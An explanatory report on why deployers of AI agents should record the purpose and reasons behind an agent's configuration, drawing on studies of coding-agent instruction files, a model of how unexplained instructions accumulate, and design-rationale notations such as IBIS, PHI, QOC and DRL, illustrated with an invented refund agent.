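# Recording why an AI agent was deployed, so that later reviewers can judge it

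## What an agent's configuration says and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. It might look up an order, edit a file, send an email or issue a payment. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent up by choosing the model, writing the instructions, connecting the agent to other software and deciding what it may do on its own. Everything the deployer sets is the agent's configuration.

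Agents can run for a long time, and an auditor, a new manager or another AI system may later need to judge whether an agent still does the job its deployer intended. This reviewer took no part in the deployment and often cannot ask anyone who did. They can learn a good deal from the configuration about what the agent must and may do, but usually much less about why the deployer wanted the agent or set it up that way. A deployment record is meant to fill that gap by stating the agent's purpose and the reasons for its configuration.

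### The parts of a configuration

An agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes in some detail. A message lists the tools available to the model, meaning the programs it can call, with notes on what each one does and how to call it. The model writes a message addressed to one of these tools. The tool runs, the software adds the result to the conversation, and the model takes its next step with that result in view. The loop stops when the model marks a message as its last. The deployer's choices surround this loop:

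- the model, including its version and often a setting for how much it reasons before acting
- the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives ahead of any request
- instruction files, which hold longer guidance on particular jobs or on the organisation's ways of working
- tools
- permissions, such as a spending limit or a rule that a person must approve certain actions
- data access, for example to customer records or a mailbox
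- triggers, the events that start the agent, such as an incoming message or a time of day.

Agent configurations are organised in different ways. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a template file with fields for the agent's name, description, system prompt, tools and place in a hierarchy of other agents. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, spreads similar content over several text files. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, lists one file for the agent's name and character, one for its "core truths" and safety boundaries, one for technical details such as the machines it can reach, and one for periodic tasks. There is also a start-up file, which the agent deletes after initialising itself, so a later reviewer may never see it.

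A coding agent's configuration is spread across even more places. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports a taxonomy in which Galster and colleagues distinguish eight ways to configure one. Besides context files, rules and settings, developers can use commands, skills, subagents, hooks and MCP configurations. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A reviewer who reads only the system prompt will miss much of what governs such an agent.

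### The layers above the configuration

The agent also works under instructions that its deployer did not write. The most general come from the company that made the model. OpenAI, for example, published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The 2025 edition similarly ranked instructions, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to "guidelines" that context alone can override. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two editions and finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

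This top layer gives reasons for many of its instructions. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new edition which says that a model should not follow instructions only literally, because it would then fail in exactly the cases its users had not foreseen. The passage also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and so substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March about the previous edition, explains that the Model Spec opens with an account of what the company is trying to achieve and why. OpenAI intends this opening to help when the rules are ambiguous, not to serve as a direct instruction to the model. OpenAI also argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

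A later reviewer of a deployed agent needs to make the same distinction, but the developer's reasons will be of little help, because they concern how the model should behave for everybody and cannot explain why one shop let it give refunds.

The policies of the deployer's organisation, such as a returns policy, a rule on who may approve spending, or a data-protection procedure, come between the model developer and the configuration. Staff may have written these policies years before the agent existed, and the agent follows them only as far as the deployer builds them into its instructions, tools or permissions. The agent's role comes next. This is the job it fills, such as refund clerk, code reviewer or appointment scheduler. The role comes closest to explaining why the agent was deployed, and in simple cases it may be enough. But it describes only a task, and people can want the same task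 done for different reasons.

### Instruction, specification, purpose, rationale and intent

People use these five words loosely, and a review can go wrong when it confuses them. A sample prompt in the 2025 Model Spec helps to distinguish them. In it, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a 9th-grade student, to hold back the answer and the full solution, and to guide the student with hints, one step at a time. The prompt gives no reason for these instructions. In the table below, the instruction comes from that prompt and the rest is invented.

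| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What someone tells the agent to do or not to do | Give hints and hold back the full solution |
| Specification | The behaviour that counts as correct | Each reply covers one step, and the final answer never appears before the student has reached it |
| Purpose | The outcome the deployer wants the agent to bring about | Students can solve such problems without help |
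| Rationale | The reasons for a choice, including the options rejected and the assumptions behind it | The teacher considered worked solutions and decided against them, expecting students to copy them out |
| Intent | Purpose and rationale together, as the deployer holds them | The teacher wants independent problem-solvers and believes that hints will produce them |

Software engineering has long distinguished specification from purpose. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from Michael Jackson, who separated the specification, which prescribes behaviour at the boundary between the machine and the world, from the requirement, which is the effect somebody wants in the world. Purpose, as used here, belongs with the requirement. The tutor could meet its specification in every conversation for a year, and so pass any test of the specification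 alone, while its students learned nothing, perhaps because the hints were too obscure.

The teacher might instead have written exactly the same instruction only to stop students cheating on graded homework. A full worked solution to an ungraded practice problem would then do no harm, whereas it might defeat the point for a teacher who wants students to solve problems independently. A reviewer who has only the prompt cannot tell which goal the teacher had.

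### Why permissions and logs do not give the purpose

Permissions limit what an agent can do, so they rule out some purposes. An agent with no payment tool, for example, was not deployed to make payments. But the same permissions are usually compatible with many purposes, and not every permission reflects a decision. In the *UniACE* template, a deployer can leave the list of tools empty, and a separate setting then determines whether the agent gets every available tool or none. If a reviewer finds that such an agent has a particular tool, it may be there by default, without anyone having considered it.

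Even a record designed for auditing can list an agent's limits without stating why it was deployed. The 2025 Model Spec called for a written scope of autonomy for agents, and its sample format had fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on tools, and free-text additional details. The purpose has no field of its own, though a deployer could put it in the free text. From the limits alone, an auditor can establish that an agent overspent, but not whether it spent the money on anything the deployer wanted.

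A more basic difficulty with logs, as Meng and colleagues point out, is that the events in them often do not correspond simply to users' actions, so analysts have to write elaborate queries to reconstruct what happened. Good forensic work can still recover a lot. The OpenClaw analysis starts from what the agent is, how it reasons and what it could do, and examines how the configuration has changed over time. The model's version is on file, and the session transcript records any change of model partway through. From these records, a reviewer could well learn when an agent's behaviour shifted, and perhaps why, but not whether the deployer would have welcomed the shift.

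Inferring an agent's purpose from its usual behaviour makes a review circular. If reviewers take an agent's purpose to be whatever it has mostly done, its usual behaviour will always match the purpose they assume, and an agent that has drifted for long enough will pass the review.

Asking the agent does not solve the problem either. OpenAI notes that its model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation or intent. If a reviewer asks such an agent what it is for, the agent can only infer an answer from much the same material the reviewer already has.

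What the configuration leaves out matters little for an agent with one obvious job and no latitude, such as one that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet. It becomes a problem when an agent can choose among several permitted actions and the best choice depends on the agent's purpose.

### Design rationale and intent debt

Engineers faced this problem long before there were agents. A design rationale explains why an artefact has the design it has. The term also names the research field, dating from 1970, that studies how to record such explanations. A bridge, a user interface or a piece of software can have a design rationale, and so can an agent's configuration. For the maths tutor, it would explain the choice of hints over worked solutions, the choice of model, and the decision whether to give the tutor access to a student's past work.

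Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, proposes the term "intent debt" for what builds up when the reasons, goals and limits that should guide later changes to a system were never made explicit or have been lost. This debt is found in documents that are missing, incomplete or out of date. Storey distinguishes it from technical debt, which comes from shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, and from cognitive debt, which builds up in people as a team loses its shared understanding of how a system works.

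Storey came to the idea partly through a student team on an entrepreneurship course. By week eight the team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When she looked into the problem with them, she found that they had not written down their reasons for certain design decisions and that nobody could explain them, even though everyone who had worked on the system was still there.

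The three debts also differ in how easily a team can reduce them later. A team can clean up old code, but Storey argues that intent is best captured at the moment of decision, because recovering it afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible. Her article is a proposal supported by a classroom case and earlier literature, and it does not measure how often recovery fails or what the consequences are. Still, a reason that exists only in someone's memory is lost when that person leaves or forgets it.

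Storey, writing about codebases, counts instructions for AI agents among the documents that can help preserve intent. They can do this if their writers include the goals and the reasons. An instruction file that contains only commands may guide the agent well without reducing the intent debt.

Staff turnover makes this worse for agents than for most documents because, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?*, running agents keep carrying out instructions long after the person responsible has moved on. They want a named person behind every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow. A reviewer can then ask that person about the decision, but only while the person can be found and still remembers it.

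### A refund agent, two years on

In an invented example, a shop deploys an agent to answer customers' refund requests. The agent may refund up to $200 without involving a person, and it refuses refunds on orders older than 60 days. It can also offer store credit.

Two years later, everyone who deployed the agent has left the shop. A reviewer finds in the logs that it now offers most customers store credit first. Its permissions allow this. It has kept to the $200 limit and turned down requests on orders that were too old, and no instruction covers which offer it should make first.

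The shop may have wanted to settle complaints quickly and fairly so that customers would come back. If so, an agent that steers people entitled to their money towards credit is probably doing damage. If the shop wanted to keep as much revenue as it could, the agent has become better at its job. Or perhaps the shop only wanted to spare its staff routine messages, and the form of the payment hardly mattered as long as customers did not write back to argue.

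The purpose of the store credit tool is just as unclear. The deployers might have intended credit to be the preferred outcome, or a fallback for customers whose original card had expired. The 60-day rule could come from a supplier's terms, fraud figures, or a guess that somebody meant to revisit.

The reviewer has to judge whether the agent still serves the purpose the shop deployed it for, based on its configuration and two years of logs.

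## What happens to agent instructions whose reasons are not written down

The refund agent would be easier to review if the shop had written a reason beside each instruction. Companies rarely publish their agents' configurations, so it is hard to say how often they record reasons. But open-source projects publish the instruction files for their coding agents with a history of every edit, which lets researchers count the reasons and see what happens to instructions without them.

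### How many instructions come with a reason

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, took a census of 22,854 popular repositories on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source software. A repository holds a project's code and its history. Each was recently active, used one of thirteen programming languages and had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had a file in their top folder named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the usual names for a coding agent's instruction file. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

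Language models did most of the reading. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, split the files into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction, regardless of line breaks. Haiku and a larger model, Sonnet, then classified the statements. The main figures come from Sonnet's classifications for a sample of 992 repositories, which Zarzycki weighted to represent all those with instruction files. A statement counted as a directive if it had binding force, whether as a duty, a ban or a permission.

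On average, 74.0% of a repository's directives came without a reason. Although 82.9% of projects gave a reason at least once, only 10.8% cited an incident or other evidence, so a reviewer who finds a reason will seldom find anything to check it against. Yet of the 1,739 files with rules on commit messages, the notes that accompany each change to the code, 12.6% require agents to describe the change and its rationale in the message.

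Some instructions may never have had a reason specific to the project. In 15.8% of repositories with instruction files, the text has the signature of a command that generates such files automatically. In 3.4%, the text includes a paragraph that appears word for word in the files of at least two other owners. Someone who asks why such a line is there may learn only that it came from a tool or another project.

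To check the models, Zarzycki coded only 60 statements, before looking at the models' answers. The models agreed with Zarzycki in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a description or a rule, but in only 43–50% on its broad subject area. They agreed with one another much more closely, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they read a statement as a person would. Zarzycki did not code for reasons, so the 74.0% figure rests on Sonnet's reading alone. Spotting a reason is probably easier than choosing a subject area, but the review did not test this.

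The census also provides no direct evidence about agents outside software development. A shop whose refund agent's instructions will only ever be read by a few employees has less incentive to explain them than a popular open-source project, which writes for strangers.

### Why another count found reasons for only 0.9%

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories and found a reason in only 0.9% of the instructions. The census implies a share of about 26%. Much of this gap probably exists because the two studies counted different things as a reason.

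Chakrabarti split files by sentence and clause into short imperatives and searched each one for phrases such as "because" and "so that". In the census, a statement could run over several lines, and a model decided from the context whether it gave a reason in any wording. Suppose a file contains "Run the tests one at a time. The test database allows a single connection." The census could treat these sentences as one directive with a reason, but the keyword search would check each sentence separately and find no reason phrase in either.

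| | Zarzycki | Chakrabarti |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a reason | An explanation in any wording, as a model judges it | A phrase such as "because" or "so that" |
| Where it has to appear | Anywhere in a statement, which may span several lines | Inside a single short imperative |
| Which instructions | Directives in the files as they stood in October 2026 | Every instruction the researcher tracked through the files' histories |
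| How the figure combines them | Average of each repository's share | Share of all instructions together |
| Which projects | At least 1,000 stars and recent activity | At least 5 stars and contributions from coding agents |

The projects differed too. Chakrabarti took the list of repositories from *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which searched projects where AI agents already contributed code. The typical project there had well under 100 stars, and maintainers of larger projects may explain their instructions more. Chakrabarti also combined the results in a way that gives long files more weight, so a long list of commands without reasons would lower the figure.

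Neither study applied its measure to the other's files, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes. The broader definition is more useful to a later reviewer because a reason helps however it is phrased, and the keyword count is better read as a lower limit. The studies seem closer on explanations that mention something that went wrong. Chakrabarti checked 100 keyword matches by hand and estimated that 1.5% of instructions state the failure they are meant to fix. In the census, roughly nine in ten repositories never cite an incident or evidence.

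### Why developers change their instructions

When an instruction file gives no reason, a reviewer can check its edit history. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,540 changes to individual rules in 83 open-source projects built with AI code editors such as Cursor. They looked for the reason behind each change in the commit message and in the other files that changed at the same time, and could identify one for only 511 changes, about a third. Their test was strict, because they counted a reason only if the message or files clearly supported it, but a later reviewer would have the same materials.

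Of those 511 changes, 29% extended the rules to new parts of a project or new features of the editor, and 26% supplied background that the AI had lacked. Another 19% updated the rules to match the code, 18% improved the rules' wording, and 6% corrected something the AI had done wrong. Only nine removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

Cai and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said that correcting the AI's errors prompts them to change their rules. The researchers attribute the contrast to a negativity bias, in which people remember frustrating errors better than routine additions. Part of the contrast may also come from letting developers choose several answers, since someone who corrects the AI once a year and adds background every week would choose both.

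A third possibility matters more for record-keeping. An agent makes a mistake during a working session, and the developer adds a rule to prevent a repeat, with the commit message "update rules" and perhaps no change to any other file. The method would then find no reason for the rule and would count the change among the 1,029 unexplained ones. If this happens often, the histories lack the reasons a reviewer would most want, namely what the agent did before the rule existed.

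Developers usually responded to errors by adding to the file. In 22 of the 32 corrections that Cai and colleagues identified, the developer wrote a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. Additions also outnumbered deletions in the 100 later edits to instruction files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled by hand. Sixty-six of these edits added instructions, while labels for deletion appeared 19 times.

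Most of the projects Cai and colleagues studied were small. Half had a single contributor, and 60% had fewer than 50 commits. Sole developers can often remember why a rule is there, so they may have felt little need to write the reason down.

### What it takes to reconstruct a missing reason

If the history doesn't explain an instruction, the reviewer can remove it and watch what changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, measured the effect of deleting rules from Skills, instruction files that a coding agent loads when it needs them. On each of eight models, deleting a rule reduced compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points. In 27 cases where the deleted rule was a duplicate, the drop was only 12 points. A reviewer who judged a duplicated rule by this drop would underestimate its importance.

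Wang and colleagues used requests designed so that the deleted rule would apply. A reviewer may not have such requests. If they remove a rule and then sample the agent's ordinary work, they could easily find no case that needs the rule and conclude that it does nothing.

Chakrabarti uses redundancy to explain why reconstruction can become so expensive. Imagine that the refund agent's file contains two instructions, written by different people:

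- A: Refuse refunds on orders older than 60 days.
- B: Check the order date first, and continue only if the order is 60 days old or less.

| Instructions left in the file | Does the agent refuse refunds on old orders? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

The reviewer removes A and sees no change. They put A back, remove B, and again see no change. Each instruction looks unnecessary, so they delete both, and the agent starts refunding orders from last year.

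The reviewer would have to test combinations of instructions to rule out every surprise of this kind. Each instruction can be in the file or out of it, so *n* instructions make 2^*n* possible files. Ten instructions give 1,024 combinations. The median file in Chakrabarti's data had 39 instructions at its last recorded version, which gives about 550 billion. Someone who already knows the reason for an instruction can write it down in a line or two, however long the file is. If a note beside B said that it only repeats A for emphasis, the reviewer could delete B without testing anything.

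At worst, 2^*n* tests are needed. A reviewer who leaves A out while testing B will find that B is now needed. Checking a whole file this way takes about *n* tests and avoids the mistake shown in the table. It may still miss the shortest adequate file, because instructions can interfere with one another as well as overlap. Each test also needs many repetitions, since an agent does not respond identically every time.

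Even a perfect test can only show what an instruction does. From it, the reviewer would learn that the agent refunds old orders when A and B are removed, but not whether the shop would still object to those refunds. If the 60-day limit came from a supplier's terms that expired last year, testing would still show that the instructions work, and the reviewer might keep them for that reason.

### Chakrabarti's model of forgetting

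Chakrabarti argues that people usually leave an instruction alone when they cannot tell why it is there. Adding one seems cheap, while deleting one might bring back an old failure. The argument becomes a model through the deletion hazard, which is the chance that an instruction disappears at a given commit if it has survived until then. Its age, *a*, is the number of commits to the file since someone added it. The hazard is the product of two probabilities:

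h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. A maintainer deletes an instruction only when both are true. Chakrabarti assumes that maintainers forget reasons at a constant rate *b*, so ρ(a) = e^(−ba).

Fitted to the repositories' histories, the model gives *b* = 0.222 per commit. The chance of recovering a reason then halves every ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1 commits. The same fit puts the chance that an instruction is surplus at 7.2%. With these numbers, an instruction has about a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first commit after its arrival, 2.4% at the fifth and 0.8% at the tenth. The risk shrinks so fast that its total over all future commits stays finite. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each commit gives 74.5%, the share of instructions that maintainers would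 never delete. (Its closeness to the census's 74.0% is a coincidence.)

If people add ten instructions per commit, seven or eight of them will therefore stay for good, and the file will keep growing in proportion to the number of commits. If each instruction instead faced a constant risk of deletion, every one would eventually go, and the file would settle at a length where deletions balanced additions.

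The 74.5% is a projection for instructions that people delete individually. It excludes cases where someone rewrites most of the file, which is the most common way for instructions to disappear.

### How real instruction files grew

In the histories that Chakrabarti collected, the average file's number of instructions grew by 226%. Much of this average comes from files with very high growth. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and 26.6% of repositories with several versions lost instructions overall. Apart from large rewrites, each commit added a net 4.7 instructions.

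Of the instructions that did disappear, 67.2% went in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file at once. Such a rewrite spares people from judging each instruction separately, but it does not seem to solve the problem for long. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite and found that they grew by 2.8% per commit before it and 4.8% after it. Across the whole collection, 60% of the additions that restated an earlier instruction brought back one that a rewrite had removed, so people had deleted some instructions that they turned out to need.

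Chakrabarti tested forgetting against four other explanations for the pattern of deletions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the histories showed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements go out of date | The risk of deletion rises with an instruction's age | The risk fell with age |
| Projects move on to new concerns | The risk rises with age, and it makes no difference who wrote the instruction | The risk fell, and authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did |
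| Fragile instructions go early and sturdy ones remain | The risk falls along a curve that flattens out | This curve fitted worse than a constant risk in the main analysis |
| Maintainers have a fixed amount of effort for tidying | The number of deletions stays level as files grow | Deletions rose with file size, though less than in proportion, and the risk still fell with age after adjusting for size |

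Chakrabarti concludes that the histories are consistent with forgetting and with none of these rival explanations. There is strong evidence that the first rival does not explain the overall pattern. Instructions can stop matching the code, but people do not become more likely to remove an instruction as it ages.

The third explanation is harder to dismiss. An alternative statistical method in the same paper gave its curve a fit of 0.54, against 0.66 for the forgetting curve, where 1 would be perfect. Under the third explanation's curve, every instruction is eventually removed, but so slowly that files still grow without limit. The finding that files grow is therefore firmer than the claim that three quarters of instructions stay for ever. The half-life is also uncertain, because a simpler estimate put the decline over the first 50 commits at about 4% per commit, while a half-life of 3.1 commits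 implies 20%.

The histories also record only when instructions disappeared, so they cannot show what anyone remembered. In the model, the whole decline comes from people forgetting reasons. But if instructions that survive their first few commits tend to be the useful ones, s(a) would fall with age and produce a similar decline with no forgetting. The finding about authors is consistent with their remembering their own reasons, but people may also feel freer to delete their own work.

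Files that contained a reason phrase at some point were 33% less likely to undergo a large rewrite, after adjustment for size and age. Reasons may help people prune instructions as they go, but the difference could also arise because careful teams both explain their instructions and maintain their files.

### An experiment with written reasons

To distinguish these possibilities, Chakrabarti ran an experiment that controlled who could see the reasons. The experiment adapts IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing a set number of sentences. In each test case, a program stores two or three such requirements, which are hidden. An AI model called the maintainer must work them out by editing an instruction file, which a second model, the executor, uses to carry out a task such as writing a haiku about Ireland.

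After each attempt, the program checks two requirements and returns a vague complaint about any failure, for example that the response has the wrong number of sentences. The maintainer can then add or delete instructions. In the next round, a new maintainer inherits the file with no memory of earlier rounds.

Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction. In it they recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a hypothesis about the hidden requirement, what would refute that hypothesis, and which other hypotheses earlier maintainers had ruled out. The software removed the comments before the executor read the file, so they could help only with maintaining the instructions.

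Chakrabarti measured the length of each file against the benchmark's original instructions. After 51 rounds in 184 test cases, files without comments were 211.3% longer than the originals, while files with comments were 1.4% longer. The extra length did not help the executor, which met 44.0% of the requirements in both conditions.

Comments could have helped in several ways. Writing one might make a maintainer think harder, or any text beside an instruction might encourage deletion. A 15-round experiment with 64 test cases and three repetitions compared these possibilities. Its measure was slightly stricter because it excluded original instructions that the executor followed without being told.

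| What the maintainers had | Length beyond the yardstick |
|---|---|
| No comments | 56.0% |
| Comments that they wrote but later maintainers never saw | 35.9% |
| Comments from unrelated test cases | −0.2% |
| Their own predecessors' comments | 12.7% |

Writing comments that nobody would read brought nearly half the benefit, apparently because having to state a reason led maintainers to make better choices at the time. The rest came from reading what earlier maintainers had written.

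The shuffled comments, taken from unrelated cases, produced the shortest files but reduced the share of requirements met by 5.1 percentage points. They seem to have led maintainers to delete useful instructions. A short file is therefore not proof of good maintenance, and recording an unrelated reason can do more harm than recording none.

The content of the comments also made a large difference. In a single run, files ended up 83.6% too long with free-form notes and 84.1% too long with no comments, but slightly below their original length with structured comments. An earlier free-form version had recorded what maintainers did but not how it turned out, and their successors built on ideas that were already failing. Chakrabarti arrived at the final structure after trying several others with the help of an automated research system, so some of its advantage may come from a close fit to this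 particular test.

### Stronger maintainers and the limits of the test

Chakrabarti changed the maintainer while keeping the executor the same, and found that more capable maintainers produced longer files. After 15 rounds without comments, files by Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.68 times their original length. Those by the more capable Sonnet 5 were 3.07 times as long as the originals, and those by Opus 5, the strongest of the three, were 6.72 times as long.

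Comments recording the reasons for instructions helped the stronger models more. They reduced the excess length by 71 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, 189 for Sonnet 5 and 351 for Opus 5. With Opus 5, they also raised the share of requirements met by 8.3 points, though with a margin of error of 7.7. Even with comments, Opus 5's files ended up more than three times their original length.

The test cases were also much simpler than a real deployment. Each needed only two or three instructions, and the requirements never changed. Feedback arrived after every round, whereas in a real deployment a rule about an unusual kind of refund might not come up for months. Chakrabarti argues that this makes the result an underestimate, because frequent feedback lets maintainers without comments learn by trial and error. That is plausible, but changing requirements could have the opposite effect by making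 old comments misleading and so less useful.

No group of maintainers learned the task well. With the benchmark's original instructions, the executor met 85.6% of the requirements. With the maintainers' files, it usually met about half as many, and the best result, from Opus 5 with comments, was about 54%. In most comparisons, comments led to shorter files of equal quality. The 51-round experiment and the comparison of maintainers each ran only once, and all the maintainers and executors came from one family of models.

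The comments recorded much less than a deployment record would need. They linked an instruction to a failure and a guess about the failure's cause, which is only part of the rationale for that instruction. The experiment had no equivalent of the shop's decision about what it wanted a refund agent to do for it. It shows that written reasons can help someone maintain a file, but not how much they would help someone judge whether an agent still serves its purpose.

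A smaller experiment used instruction files from 11 real repositories. One model reconstructed a comment for each instruction from the project's history, and another pruned the files with or without those comments. It removed 17.1% of the instructions when it had the comments and 6.0% when it didn't. Chakrabarti then had the executor attempt tasks from each project's later history and scored its work against the instructions that the project had kept. The executor followed 44.2% of them using files pruned with comments, 37.6% using files pruned without comments, and 42.1% using the original files. Most of the difference between the two pruned versions therefore came from pruning without comments making the files worse. Chakrabarti warns that automated pruning will sometimes remove instructions that had good reasons, and advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting any instruction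 that matters for safety.

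## Notations for recording the reasons behind a decision

Each structured comment in Chakrabarti's experiment explained a single instruction. Since 1970, design researchers have developed notations that cover a whole decision: the question somebody faced, the answers they considered and their reasons for choosing one. Some record the history of a debate, with its proposals and objections. Others lay out the options so that a reader can compare them, whether or not anyone argued about them at the time.

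As a test case, suppose the shop considered limits of $100, $200 and $500 for its refund agent, and compared them on speed for customers, losses from mistaken refunds, and staff time. It chose $200 because nine in ten requests were for less than that and it could afford errors of that size.

### IBIS: issues, positions and arguments

The oldest of these notations is the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which Kunz and Rittel introduced in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). They meant it for planning political decisions. Their abstract, which appears on CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, mentions three versions that government agencies were trying out by hand. IBIS is a method, despite its name, and people can follow it without a computer. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*,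 describe how it works:

1. Someone raises an issue, which is a question the group wants to deliberate.
2. Members of the group propose positions, or possible answers. These can exclude one another.
3. They add arguments for and against each position.
4. They resolve the issue by deciding which positions to accept and which to reject.

The group can also link issues to one another with labels such as "more general than", "replaces" and "temporal successor of", and draw the result as a map.

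Rittel believed that design problems have no objective test for settling disagreements, so that ending a debate always takes judgement and some politics. The refund limit is a small example, since no calculation can tell the shop how much money it should risk to save customers a wait. In IBIS, the decision might look like this:

- Issue: How much may the agent refund without involving a person?
  - Position: Up to $500 (rejected)
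    - For: Fewer customers would have to wait for a member of staff.
    - Against: A single mistake could cost $500.
      - Reply: Only one request in ten is for $200 or more, so such mistakes would be rare.
  - Position: Up to $100 (rejected)
    - For: A single mistake could cost no more than $100.
    - Against: Staff would have to deal with more of the requests.
  - Position: Up to $200 (accepted)
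    - For: Nine in ten requests are for less than this, so most customers would get an answer at once.
    - For: The shop can bear errors of this size.

The reply under the $500 position follows gIBIS, a graphical computer version of IBIS in which one argument can object to another. A reviewer can see from this record that somebody defended the higher limit, and how. But the record contains no answer to the reply, so the reviewer cannot tell why it failed to persuade the others. The comparison is also uneven, because nobody wrote down what a $500 limit would do for staff time. They may have overlooked it or thought it too obvious.

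Lee (1989), in *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment*, criticises gIBIS for having no place to record goals, which are left implicit in the arguments. For example, the objection that a mistake could cost $500 matters only if the shop wants to limit its losses, but the record doesn't state that goal. If the shop later insured itself against mistaken refunds, a reviewer would have to read every argument to find the ones that no longer mattered.

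### PHI: issues that serve other issues

Raymond McCall, who wrote the 1991 article with Fischer and others, had found two further omissions in IBIS. It had no way to show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and it left out questions that nobody debates. McCall's alternative, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues or PHI, counts every design question as an issue and replaces most of the old labels with a single relation:

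- Issue A serves issue B when the answer people give to A affects their answer to B, and only then.
- A is a subissue of B if and only if A serves B and someone raised B before A.

A PHI map therefore looks roughly like a tree, although two issues can share a subissue. One root issue at the top stands for the whole project. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, the root issue is what the design of a kitchen should be, and lower issues include where to put the sink, the stove and the windows. The map also includes the size of the family, which influences the design but doesn't need to be debated.

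For the refund limit, part of a PHI map might be:

- How should the shop handle refund requests?
  - How much may the agent refund without involving a person?
    - How large are most refund requests?
    - How large an error can the shop bear?

The shop can look up the answers to the bottom two questions. Fischer and colleagues say that IBIS ignores such questions, although Kunz and Rittel's abstract lists "questions of fact" among its elements. The criticism may apply more to how people used IBIS than to how its inventors described it. PHI's links are a clearer improvement over IBIS. If prices rise and typical refunds grow with them, a reviewer can follow the link from the size of requests to the limit that depended on it.

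A reviewer can also follow the links up from the limit to the shop's reasons for having an agent. They will find the agent's purpose there only if someone raised it as an issue, for instance by asking what the shop wanted refunds to achieve.

PHI also records positions and arguments, but it arranges issues by how they depend on each other instead of by the order of discussion. This makes it a less complete history of the debate than IBIS but a better guide to what a change would affect.

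### QOC: questions, options and criteria

QOC (questions, options and criteria) is a notation for the space of options. The question identifies a choice, the options are possible answers, and the criteria are the standards for comparing them. In *Design Rationale*, Horner and Atwood (2006) say that MacLean and colleagues suggested QOC because it fits the way people naturally discuss designs. Designers are supposed to build the analysis alongside the product rather than transcribe their discussions, and can include options that nobody proposed at the time.

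The table below uses the refund limit as an example. A plus means an option does well on a criterion, and a minus means it does badly.

| How much may the agent refund without involving a person? | Speed for customers | Loss from errors | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | − | + | − |
| $200 (chosen) | + | + | + |
| $500 | + | − | + |

The analyst can attach evidence to the marks. The figure of nine in ten supports the pluses for speed and staff time in the $200 row, and the shop's ability to bear errors of that size supports the plus for loss.

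Here every option has a mark on every criterion, so the gaps in the IBIS version are gone. But $200 now appears to have no disadvantages, because a plus can mean anything from adequate to excellent. Compared with $200, a limit of $500 would speed up answers for at most one customer in ten and make the largest possible error on a single refund two and a half times as big. A limit of $100 would halve that error. The shop decided that the extra speed was not worth the extra risk, but the marks do not show this trade-off.

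A tidy table can also mislead reviewers about how the shop reached its decision, because an analyst might have added the $100 row afterwards to complete the comparison. An IBIS record is uneven, but it gives better evidence of how carefully people deliberated.

### DRL: goals, alternatives and claims

Lee designed the Decision Representation Language (DRL) to record both the options and the argument about them. Its main objects are alternatives, goals and claims. The decision is the top-level goal, written as "Choose X for Y". Users can break it into subgoals and record how important each goal is.

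When someone adds an alternative, the software links it to every existing goal with a relation called "facilitates" and marks each link as unevaluated. Missing comparisons are therefore visible, unlike in IBIS. Each relation is also a claim that people can support, deny or qualify. The shop could record the claim that a $200 limit facilitates keeping losses low, and support it with the claim that the shop can bear errors of that size. It could then qualify the supporting claim with "as long as profits hold up".

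Lee deliberately does not distinguish facts from claims, because supposed facts often turn out to be wrong. Instead, each claim has a plausibility. In one of the paper's examples, the programming language Interlisp is worth considering only while the one company selling it survives. If the company collapses, a team that has recorded this dependence will know which parts of its reasoning to revisit.

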